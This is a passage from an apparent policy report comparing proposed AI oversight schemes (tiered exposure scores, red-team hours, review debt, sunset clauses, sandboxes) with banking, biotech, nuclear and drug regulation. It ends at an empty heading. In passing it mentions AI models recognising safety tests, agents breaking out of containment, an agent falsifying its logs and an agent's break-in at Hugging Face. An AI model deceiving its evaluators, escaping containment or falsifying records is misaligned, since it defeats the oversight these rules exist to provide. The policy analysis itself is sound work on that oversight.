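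A second part of the formula depends on the whole economy. When lending grows much faster than national income, regulators can require an extra "countercyclical" buffer of up to 2.5%. The Basel guide bases this buffer on how far the ratio of credit to GDP is above its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, then rises steadily to the full 2.5% at 10 points, so it is 1.25% at a gap of 6 points. National authorities can depart from the guide. They usually give banks a year's notice of an increase but can cut the buffer immediately, as the Bank of England did in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending through the pandemic.

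The formula itself needs adjusting from time to time. The Federal Reserve sets part of the largest American banks' capital requirement using a yearly stress test that estimates their losses in a hypothetical recession. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed's board voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to seek comments on the test's scenarios and models annually. If the test implied a buffer of 3% last year and 5% this year, a bank would now need 4%. Averaging helps banks plan, but it delays half the effect of a real increase in risk by a year. An AI regulator could rarely accept such a delay, because a year can bring several generations of models. It also couldn't publish its test questions for comment without helping developers train models that pass.

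### Mehta's version for AI

Mehta's framework applies this design to models that developers use inside their own companies. It replaces the financial buffers with safeguards such as network isolation, independent audits and limits on how fast a company gives a model more users or tools. Three scores determine how much of this protection a model needs.

The first score is a model's exposure, which Mehta calls effective compute-at-risk. It is training compute multiplied by autonomy and reach, each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's leaders. If a company discloses little about a model, officials use a wide range for each factor and base the safeguards on the upper end, so disclosing less leads to stricter requirements.

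The second score counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, known as red-teaming:

weighted red-team hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

An hour of testing counts for more if the tester is independent of the developer and can examine the model's inner workings. An hour with full access is weighted 1.0, with permission to fine-tune the model 0.7, with a generous allowance of ordinary queries 0.4, and with basic queries 0.2.

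The third is a robustness score from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model refuses forbidden requests, follows policy and limits its use of tools when testers put it under pressure or give it long tasks.

Mehta works through a hypothetical Model X, a research agent that about 400 staff use at a leading laboratory. It took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It has broad access to tools and a persistent memory but is not allowed to deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85). Its reach is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25), which is high for an internal tool because the agent writes to a software pipeline that feeds other products. The central estimate of exposure is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15 × 10^25, and the upper estimate is 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it only because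 officials use the upper estimate.

Mehta blames this on the laboratory's partial disclosure of the agent's tools. But settling the autonomy figure at 0.70 would not by itself take Model X out of the tier, because its score would still be 5.25 × 10^25 with the upper figure for reach. The laboratory would do better to settle the reach figure, because fixing it at 0.15 would keep the score to about 3.8 × 10^25 even with the upper figure for autonomy.

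Three teams have tested the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the laboratory is 412 short. It could make up the difference with 412 hours from fully independent testers with full access, or about 1,370 more hours from its own staff. Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75, because it behaves less consistently on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The laboratory would therefore have to isolate the model from most of the network, stop it writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit, add no new users or tools, and pay for an outside evaluation.

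### Why isolation nearly erases the score

Because the exposure formula multiplies its factors, one small factor can cancel two large ones. If the laboratory moved Model X into a sealed environment with a reach of 0.001, its central score would drop to 2.1 × 10^23, below that of an unrestricted model trained with only as much compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020. Such a low score would be reasonable if the seal were certain to hold, but the incidents of 2026 happened in environments that developers believed were adequately contained.

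Mehta's minimum value for reach limits this effect, but he doesn't say how large it should be. With a minimum of 0.05, the sealed Model X would score 1.05 × 10^25, fifty times higher but only about a fifth of the way to the strictest tier. Its central score would reach that tier only with a minimum of about 0.24. That is more than the model's reach before isolation, so the laboratory would no longer get lighter controls for isolating it. A modest minimum is a useful correction, but it can't represent both the benefit of isolating a model and the danger that the isolation fails.

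Autonomy has no such minimum. A model that only answers questions would score close to zero even if its answers helped somebody make a weapon, because the formula measures the danger from a misaligned agent and largely leaves out misuse. Mehta partly covers this gap with a separate trigger. If a model exceeds a threshold in a test for dangerous capabilities, its controls tighten at once. This trigger is more reliable than the multiplied score for the most serious dangers, because a good result on another measure can't offset it.

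Scoring models relative to the industry's leaders can also loosen controls on a model that has not changed or become any safer. Suppose a competitor releases a product with twice the reach of anything before it. Model X's reach score then falls from 0.15 to 0.075, and its upper exposure estimate falls to about 3.2 × 10^25, which takes it out of the strictest tier. A fixed scale would avoid this, though officials would have to update it as the technology advanced.

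### Untested weights and gaming

The access weights and tier boundaries are placeholders, and Mehta says a pilot would have to calibrate them. Nobody has shown that an hour with full access reveals five times as much as an hour of basic queries. Raising the independence weight for the laboratory's own team from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase Model X's total from 588 hours to 828 without any further testing.

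Developers would have good reason to exploit such choices. When regulators let banks calculate risk weights with their own models, some banks chose assumptions that made their assets look safer. Basel's final reforms limit the gain by requiring a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

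Mehta would similarly have officials publish standard tables for autonomy and reach, make companies disclose both their own score and the standard one, and let outsiders audit the figures. Repeated probing of the same weakness would earn less credit, so a company couldn't fill its quota with easy work. These precautions are sensible but less effective for the robustness score, because a model may recognise the tests.

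Mehta also proposes a countercyclical element. Controls would tighten across the industry when capabilities surged and relax when progress slowed, with an index of recent growth as a public reference point. He thinks rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive changes of government. But slower progress doesn't make existing models any less dangerous. Regulators release bank buffers in a downturn because banks then need the money to cover losses, whereas an AI safeguard isn't a reserve to be spent. The timing should also be reversed. Bank regulators raise the buffer slowly and cut it fast because the emergency they face is a shortage of lending. AI officials need to tighten controls fast, since their emergency is a dangerous model, and can relax them slowly.

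Mehta acknowledges other limits to the comparison. Accountants can check a bank's balance sheet, but there is no equivalent record of an AI system's capability. Investors and lenders constantly reprice a bank's risk, and central banks can supply emergency money if its buffers fail, but nobody can do the same for a misaligned system that is spreading. Ratios and tiers could therefore give false assurance, he says, so he wants to test the scores in exercises before anyone relies on them.

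### Scheduled reviews

The AI Act sets several dates for reviewing its rules. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as more efficient algorithms or hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a quick form of EU law that the Parliament or the Council of member governments can block. Under Article 97, this power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either institution objects.

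The original text of the European Commission's *Article 112* also requires a yearly check on the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and a broader report by 2 August 2028 and every four years thereafter. A yearly check is about right for the lists, but four years between broad reports is very long for frontier AI. In August 2024, four years before the first broad report is due, OpenAI had not yet released o1, its first reasoning model. The Commission's power to change the compute threshold at any time is therefore more useful than the scheduled report.

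California reviews its law more often but gives the reviewers less power. The Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. Large developers must also review their own safety frameworks every year, and must publish and justify any important change within 30 days. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California will need to deal with challenges it doesn't yet cover well, such as AI that fully automates AI research. The annual reviews could address these if legislators act on the recommendations.

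#### Laws and permissions that expire

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. Mehta supports them for AI because a later government might misuse a reporting system set up by a friendlier one, and having to renew the system would give legislators a regular chance to end it. A sunset clause also requires those who want to keep a restriction to argue for it, which suits restrictions whose drawbacks grow over time.

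A useful safeguard can lapse for reasons unrelated to risk. An American programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants against terrorists expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Inspectors lost the power to enter the plants, even though the plants still held the same chemicals. For controls on catastrophic risks, it would be safer to keep the rule in force and require officials to decide by a set date whether to tighten, keep or relax it, and to publish their decision and reasons.

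Expiry works better for permissions. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give each AI agent in an organisation a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the access it needs for that purpose, and a date on which it stops unless somebody renews it. In a 2026 survey they cite, 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work, and only a fifth had a procedure for taking old agents out of service. They treat the survey as rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned it. Forgetting to renew an agent causes some inconvenience, but a forgotten agent with no expiry date keeps its access.

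### Europe's postponement of its high-risk rules

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act before much of it had taken effect. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit assessment or policing, were due to apply on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and machinery were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The duties on providers of frontier models stayed in force, and the National Law Review warns companies not to read the changes as a general pause.

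The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavy burden of compliance to the late arrival of both the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and the national bodies that would supervise them. Member states were due to notify the Commission of their contact point for AI supervision by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

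The EU relaxed the timetable because its own preparations were behind, without finding that hiring software had become less risky. The decision is defensible under the proportionality test, since a company that has to guess what a missing standard will require may spend heavily and still guess wrong. But people whom an algorithm turns down for a job or a loan in the meantime will have fewer protections than the original law promised.

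The Commission first proposed to start the rules once the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the final law has fixed dates instead. Tying the start to the standards could have brought protection sooner, but companies would not have known when to be ready, and those that help write the standards would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove both problems, but if the standards are late again, the rules will be due to start without them, as before.

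The same amendment also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Gao reports that the ban applies from 2 December 2026. The amendment cites the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption. Legislators could act within months because they had clear evidence of harm and didn't need to wait for technical standards.

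### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers and spread. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its estimated risk.

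In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed rules for the researchers it funded. The rules banned some experiments, assigned others to one of four levels of physical containment, and often required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. NIH began loosening the rules substantially within three years. By the early 1980s, most of this research was exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment.

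Several kinds of evidence supported the change. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it died out in their intestines within days. Infectious disease specialists who met in 1977 concluded that adding foreign genes was very unlikely to make this strain capable of causing an epidemic. NIH scientists then ran a version of the feared experiment inside a maximum-containment laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The bacteria did not infect the mice.

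The historian Susan Wright has argued that politics mattered as well. In her account, the scientists narrowed the question to whether one laboratory strain could cause an epidemic, at a time when they wanted to avoid legislation and companies were becoming interested in the technology. Asilomar's organisers had also left biological weapons off the agenda. There was good evidence about the accident that people feared most, but little about deliberate misuse, which is a large part of the worry about AI.

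### Whether AI could supply comparable evidence

AI developers can run something like the mouse experiment by making a model as dangerous as they can under containment and measuring the result. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to do harm in biology and hacking, and found that it performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had not rated High in either field. This kind of test is much better evidence than a record of harmless answers, because it tests what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

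Such evidence goes out of date faster in AI. The *E. coli* strain was essentially the same organism in 1979 as in 1975, so a result about it stayed useful for years. A result about gpt-oss doesn't carry over to a stronger model, and it may stop holding for gpt-oss itself if people find better ways to modify it.

Records of ordinary use can justify relaxing controls on common, limited harms. If a filter blocks thousands of chemistry students a week and reviewers find almost no dangerous requests among them, the company can safely narrow it, and can widen it again if misuse increases. A clean record is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack might mean that the safeguards work, that the models aren't much help, or that nobody capable has tried. Whether to relax the safeguards depends on which explanation is right, and controlled trials that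 compare what novices achieve with and without a model can help to determine that.

Tightening a control needs less evidence than relaxing one. A single agent that breaks out of its test environment shows that breakouts are possible, while many months without a breakout show only that they are uncommon under those conditions. A regulator that relaxes a control should start with steps it can reverse, such as admitting more vetted customers, before it allows the release of weights.

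### Review debt

Evidence can guide a decision only if somebody has time to examine it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of model, the time to build and the time to check. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose scope it set in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

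Neither number has a natural safe value, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality and checking need not be quicker than building. The numbers are meant to reveal "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or deploys a new model before it has properly assessed the important uncertainties and incidents of the last one.

For example, suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, and its only review team needs six months to review each one. When the fourth model is ready, a year after the first, the team has just finished reviewing the second, so its latest findings are two models out of date. A second team would remove the queue, but each review would still end two months after the next model was ready. Extra staff can shorten the wait and perhaps some of the work, but they can't shorten a test that requires running an agent for weeks.

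Under this proposal, each laboratory would state in advance what it must finish before the next important step. The list might include certain evaluations, a review of every serious incident, and a written decision to fix or accept each known uncertainty. Review debt would then act as a self-adjusting control, because a company that fell behind would have to slow down until it caught up. At first, companies would only publish the rule and the two numbers, because a binding pause would penalise whichever company adopted it first. Contracts or law would make the pause binding later.

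Companies could manipulate these figures too, by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. Under the proposal, an outside supervisor would eventually keep the clocks and the raw records. A public list of unresolved findings, with the date of each, would be harder to distort than the two durations. It would also be more useful to a regulator, because one open question about why an agent falsified its logs matters more than ten about a chatbot's tone.

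### Politics and systemically important firms

American financial regulation shows how much a control can change while the underlying risk stays much the same. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators under the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, as systemically important, which puts it under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules.

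Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, describes how the council's guidance has changed with successive administrations:

| Year | President | Approach to designation |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Obama | Designate individual companies |
| 2019 | Trump | Deal with risky activities first; designate a company only if the benefits justify the costs, after assessing how likely it is to get into trouble |
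| 2023 | Biden | Drop all three of those conditions |
| 2026 (proposed) | Trump | Restore them, and consider economic growth |

The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife in 2013 and 2014, and none is still designated. It released GE Capital in 2016, under the administration that had imposed the label, because the company had sold most of its business and posed less risk. MetLife overturned its designation in court that year, partly because the council had not considered its costs, and the council dropped its appeal after the change of administration. The council released AIG and Prudential during Trump's first term. The 2023 guidance made designation easier again, but American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the council has not designated any company in more than a decade.

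Officials also disagree about whether the designation power should exist. In December 2025, the chair of the SEC, the American securities regulator, called designation misguided from the start and warned that it could become a weapon for "an activist Council" (SEC, 2025). Supporters would answer that the insurer AIG needed a government rescue of more than $180 billion in 2008.

An unused power can also weaken without any formal change. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of federal inspectors general, found that the council's designation committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had not selected any company for designation and that other committees were watching for risks. The inspectors accepted this and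 suggested changing the charter. They gave no opinion on whether the 2023 guidance was adequate, because the council was already replacing it. The U.S. Treasury (2026) reported in July that the council was still working on the final version of the new guidance, and *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), an account of the council's September meeting, mentions no vote on it.

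Parts of the 2026 proposal would suit AI badly. A company or its regulators would have 180 days to address a serious risk before the council moved to a full review. That is reasonable for an insurer, whose investments change slowly, but an AI developer could release a new model in that time. The council would also have to assess how likely the company is to get into trouble. Insurers have a long history of failures on which to base that assessment, but frontier developers have none, so the same requirement could prevent anyone from designating them. Mehta proposes a similar label for "systemically important" AI laboratories and acknowledges that such designation systems are subject to political cycles.

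The proposal would, however, make later reversals harder in one way, by moving the council's methods for judging risk into an appendix to its regulations, which the council has promised not to change without public notice and comment. A future council could still rewrite the methods, but it would have to publish its reasons first. The same procedure would be a good way to slow the relaxing of AI controls. It would be too slow for tightening them after an incident, so officials would also need the power to tighten controls immediately for a few months while the public comments on whether the change should last.

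## What oversight costs innovation

When officials can tighten controls overnight, developers have to plan without knowing what next year's rules will require. That uncertainty holds back innovation, and may do more damage than the money companies spend on complying. Oversight can also help innovation, for example by reassuring a hospital that an AI system is safe to buy. Economists have measured several of these effects in other industries, but hardly any in AI.

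### How rules can slow innovation or help it

Suppose a startup is building an AI system that reads X-rays, and a new rule requires it to test the system and get approval. The direct cost is staff time and fees. If approval takes six months, the startup also pays salaries for that time with nothing to sell, and patients wait longer for the system. If the rule is vague, investors may hold back because they can't tell whether the product will be legal. Much of the compliance cost is the same however many customers a company has, so it takes a larger share of a small company's income than of a large competitor's. The founders may also move to a country with lighter rules, in which case their home country loses the company even though the invention still reaches the world.

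A rule that requires outside checks of AI systems can also help a startup win customers. Hospitals that can't judge an AI system themselves may buy one that an outsider has checked. If all hospitals accept the same test, the startup can take it once instead of answering a different questionnaire for each buyer. And if the rule stops a careless competitor from harming patients, it may spare the industry harsher rules later.

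Researchers can study the losses more easily because they can count patents, apps and investment deals, but not the accidents that a rule prevented. The published studies therefore probably make regulation look worse for innovation than it is.

### What it costs to comply with AI laws

There seems to be no good public estimate of what California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act costs a company. Maldonado calls the burden on developers of harmless models a "compliance tax" but gives no figure. *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, a 2025 Disruptive Competition Project essay by the law professor Martin Ebers, warns of "rigid compliance costs" if New York required outside audits, also without giving a figure.

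The available cost estimates for the EU's AI Act mostly concern high-risk uses such as hiring software. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost a company with none of the required practices in place up to an extra 17% of its investment in a high-risk system. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that later published Maldonado's article, then predicted that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the Commission's study replied that the think tank had misread their work, because most AI is not high-risk and many companies already do some of what the Act requires. In November 2025 the Commission estimated that simplifying EU digital laws would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers data and cybersecurity rules as well as AI, and the Commission published it while trying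 to get the changes adopted.

There is no real estimate for frontier developers, but an invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a company employs 40 people on compliance at $500,000 each and pays outside evaluators $10 million, or $30 million a year in total. This would add about 0.4% to the budget of a leading laboratory that spends $8 billion a year on research and development. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would add less than 4%. But for a company that has just passed the states' $500 million revenue threshold, $30 million is 6% of sales.

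Delaying a release could easily cost the leading laboratory more than its compliance staff do. If it expects a new model to bring in $1.2 billion a year, each month of delay costs it about $100 million in sales. The burden is also greater than the financial cost if writing safety reports takes up the time of the few researchers who would otherwise be improving the models or making them safer.

### French companies just below 50 employees

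Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labour rules that apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. These companies must set up works councils with budgets of at least 0.3% of payroll, create health and safety committees and appoint union representatives. The economists found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold, as one would expect if managers were avoiding growth.

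Companies of different sizes may differ in other ways too, so the economists also tracked how the same companies responded when demand rose in their export markets for reasons outside their control. Companies usually innovate more when their market grows, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. In the economists' model of the French economy, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These estimates depend much more on the model's assumptions than the drop in innovation just below the threshold does.

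The rules discouraged only incremental inventions. A company that was going to cross the threshold anyway tended to aim for an invention big enough to justify the cost. If AI developers behave similarly, a size threshold would discourage modest improvements more than breakthroughs.

The state laws' $500 million revenue threshold creates the same kind of incentive. If crossing it costs a company $10 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $50 million in annual sales to be as well off as before. A slow-growing business might stay below the threshold for years. But a developer whose annual sales double every year would add that $50 million in about seven weeks, so the threshold is unlikely to hold back companies at the frontier.

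### Apps and investment after the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps. They did not put a value on the extra privacy.

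The study has no good comparison group, because the GDPR protects Europeans wherever an app's developer is based. In a 2022 response, University of Oxford researchers pointed out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the law took effect, and Apple's store had no comparable drop. This is a strong objection to blaming the GDPR for the disappearances, but a weaker one to blaming it for the fall in new apps, although Google had also changed how it reviewed and ranked them. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers and found that one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law clearly had some effect, but probably a smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

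The study's most useful finding for AI is that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers and investors can't reliably predict which ideas will succeed, so a rule that discourages many small experiments also prevents some that would have succeeded. This matters more for the thousands of businesses building on AI models than for the handful of companies training the largest ones.

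*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared changes in investment in young technology companies in Europe and the United States over the same period, so that a worldwide boom or slump would not distort the result. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that European companies made 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones, and that the fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data. The researchers suggested that uncertainty was partly to blame, because national authorities might enforce the law differently and many small companies were waiting to see how the big platforms would comply.

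This comparison can exaggerate the loss if investors move their money from Europe to America. Suppose each has 100 deals and ten move. Europe then has 90 and America 110, so Europe appears to be 18% behind, although it has lost only 10% and the total number of deals has not changed. There is evidence that some of this happened. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) later found, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, that the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%, while the 12.98% fall in those led by European investors was too small to distinguish from chance.

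The original data end in April 2019, so they cannot show whether investment recovered once companies understood the law. The Data Catalyst Institute, which promoted the first study as a warning about restricting data, acknowledged that the long-run effect was unclear. It also supported two researchers who worked on the second study. These facts don't make the numbers wrong, but the numbers describe an adjustment period. The EU's late technical standards for high-risk AI could cause similar uncertainty. But a frontier developer with billions in funding is much less likely to lose its investors over a reporting duty.

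### Delays in drug approval

Drug regulation provides the best evidence on delay. After 1962, when American companies first had to prove that a new drug worked, the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law in a 1973 study. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless.

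Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and the agency has agreed to deadlines in return. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

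Much of the delay, then, came from a shortage of staff. Governments could shorten the wait for AI evaluations by hiring more testers, without making the tests easier. Deadlines carry more risk, especially if a model reaches the market automatically when time runs out. The life-year estimates do not transfer to AI. Regulators know which patients a drug would have treated, but a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to make the same calculation.

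### Nuclear construction and the cost of accidents

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that safety rules priced out of the market. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) tries to measure how much of the rise in construction costs those rules caused. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the rise in the cost of an American plant between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Direct interference from safety inspections and procedures caused about 30% of that increase, and the rest came from design changes, falling productivity and other causes.

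Some of the remaining 70% was also indirectly due to safety rules. One purpose of the new designs was safety, and constant inspections may have hurt workers' morale. But the containment building made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost in the early years, so its history may not represent the whole plant.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) models why a typical American plant of 1987 cost $1.31 billion more than a well-run one. Redoing work accounted for 47.7% of the difference. The paper attributes 42.7% of that rework to the designers and managers and 36.1% to the regulator, whose share is about 17% of the whole overrun. These shares depend heavily on assumptions, because the researchers chose scores for the contractors' competence and assigned the leftover rework to the regulator. Like Eash-Gates and colleagues, they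 found that regulation was a large cause of higher costs but far from the only one.

Rework is particularly expensive when a regulator changes the required design of a half-built nuclear plant, as happened repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s. An AI regulator can usually avoid this by applying a new rule to the next training run. Waiting for the next run delays the rule much less than waiting for the next reactor would, because a run takes months and a reactor takes years.

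In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though long-term studies found no detectable harm to public health. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, describes how the regulator paused licensing and then imposed hundreds of new requirements, including on plants already under construction. Those plants cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build, according to median figures from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in several countries.

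Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accused that study of using data selectively and objected that it left out interest. Leaving out interest probably understates the cost increase after Three Mile Island, because a plant that takes twice as long to build accrues much more interest.

Three Mile Island supports the argument that safety rules can protect an industry from worse rules later. One company's accident raised costs for all its competitors, including careful ones. But rules do not guarantee that protection. According to the Breakthrough Institute, stricter requirements in the early 1970s had already made reactors about 25% more expensive, and the accident still happened. An AI rule can prevent a similar backlash only if it makes a serious incident less likely.

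### Whether trust speeds adoption

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects safety rules to speed up adoption, because people avoid AI they distrust. It also hopes Britain will sell AI testing and auditing services abroad. It calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

At that scale, the effect of rules on adoption matters far more than the cost of paperwork. If safety rules raised or lowered the gain by 1%, the economy would be £4 billion larger or smaller in the tenth year. The committee's argument therefore depends on whether rules encourage or discourage adoption, and there is little evidence on this. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of people said they used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Many people evidently use AI they don't trust, but hospitals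 and banks are probably more cautious because they are responsible for what happens to their patients and customers.

Rules build trust only if they make AI safer or help buyers recognise safe products. A label that every product gets does neither. Sales of auditing services benefit the economy if the audits prevent losses or replace more expensive checks. The sales alone are not a gain, because one company's income from audits is another company's cost.

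Industry critics have a stronger case about uncertainty than about compliance costs. Ebers objected that New York's original bill required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks without defining the term, and banned releasing a model if safeguards could not prevent those risks. A developer could have spent heavily and still broken the law. He also thought it unfair to hold developers responsible for misuse they can't foresee, and noted that open-source developers have little contact with their users. The Disruptive Competition Project, which published his essay, belongs to a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. Amendments have since brought the law much closer to California's.

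His proposal to share duties with companies that modify or use a model is reasonable, because a hospital, for example, knows more about its patients than the developer does. But it would not reduce the total cost, and could increase it by bringing thousands of smaller businesses under the law. His alternative, that legislators wait until people can identify the risks of frontier models more clearly, would have left nothing in place for the incidents of 2026.

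### Exemptions for small companies

Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small companies, so exempting those companies is the simplest way to protect competition. The French evidence suggests that duties should not jump suddenly when a company crosses the size threshold. A law could phase them in over the next two or three years, or add them in several steps as the company grows.

Fully exempting small developers would protect the public less than testing their models, because a small company can have a dangerous model. The government could pay for the tests instead. If a test for dangerous capabilities costs $800,000, testing one model a year from each of 20 small developers would cost taxpayers $16 million a year. The developers would avoid most of the fixed cost of compliance, and officials would still learn what the models can do.

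### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2015, for new financial products. Each company gets a case officer who explains the rules and helps it apply for permission to operate. The authority accepted 118 of 375 applicants in the first five rounds.

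*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared companies that had entered the sandbox with others that entered in later rounds. Over the two years after entry, companies raised 15% more capital, or about $700,000, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. Their survival rate was also higher, at 75% compared with 60% for similar companies that never took part. The funding gains were larger for small and young companies and smaller for those whose chief executives already knew financial law. This suggests the sandbox helped by reducing uncertainty about the rules and about the companies.

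*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) questions whether participants benefit from the sandbox. It found that they did better than similar outsiders but did not improve after taking part, possibly because the regulator picked companies that were already stronger. The funding comparison used only 38 participants and 38 matched companies, so it could have missed a moderate effect. However, more startups entered an industry, and raised more money, after one of its companies joined the sandbox. Other companies may have learned from that company what the regulator would accept.

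The AI Act requires EU countries to set up sandboxes for AI. These are likely to help startups that make products for regulated fields such as medicine, because those startups face much the same problem as the British financial companies. Frontier developers probably need this help less, since they rarely lack money or lawyers. A financial regulator can also limit the damage from a trial by capping the number of customers, but an AI agent can harm people who never signed up, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A sandbox for frontier models would therefore need effective containment as well as a case officer to help the developer.

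### Safe harbours

A safe harbour legally protects a company from a penalty or a lawsuit if it follows a specified standard. Since 2018, Ohio has let businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework use that as a defence if customers sue them over a data breach. The AI Act has a narrower version, which spares sandbox participants from fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith but leaves them liable for any harm to others.

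This directly answers the critics' complaint about vague rules, because a company knows in advance what is enough. But it gives companies little reason to do more than the standard requires, even after they learn that it is inadequate, and standards for frontier models could become inadequate within months. Legislators could reduce this problem by making the protection expire with each version of the standard and denying it to any company that knowingly ignored a serious danger. Protection from fines is easier to justify than protection from lawsuits, because the latter would leave victims to pay for the harm.

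### One national rule instead of many state rules

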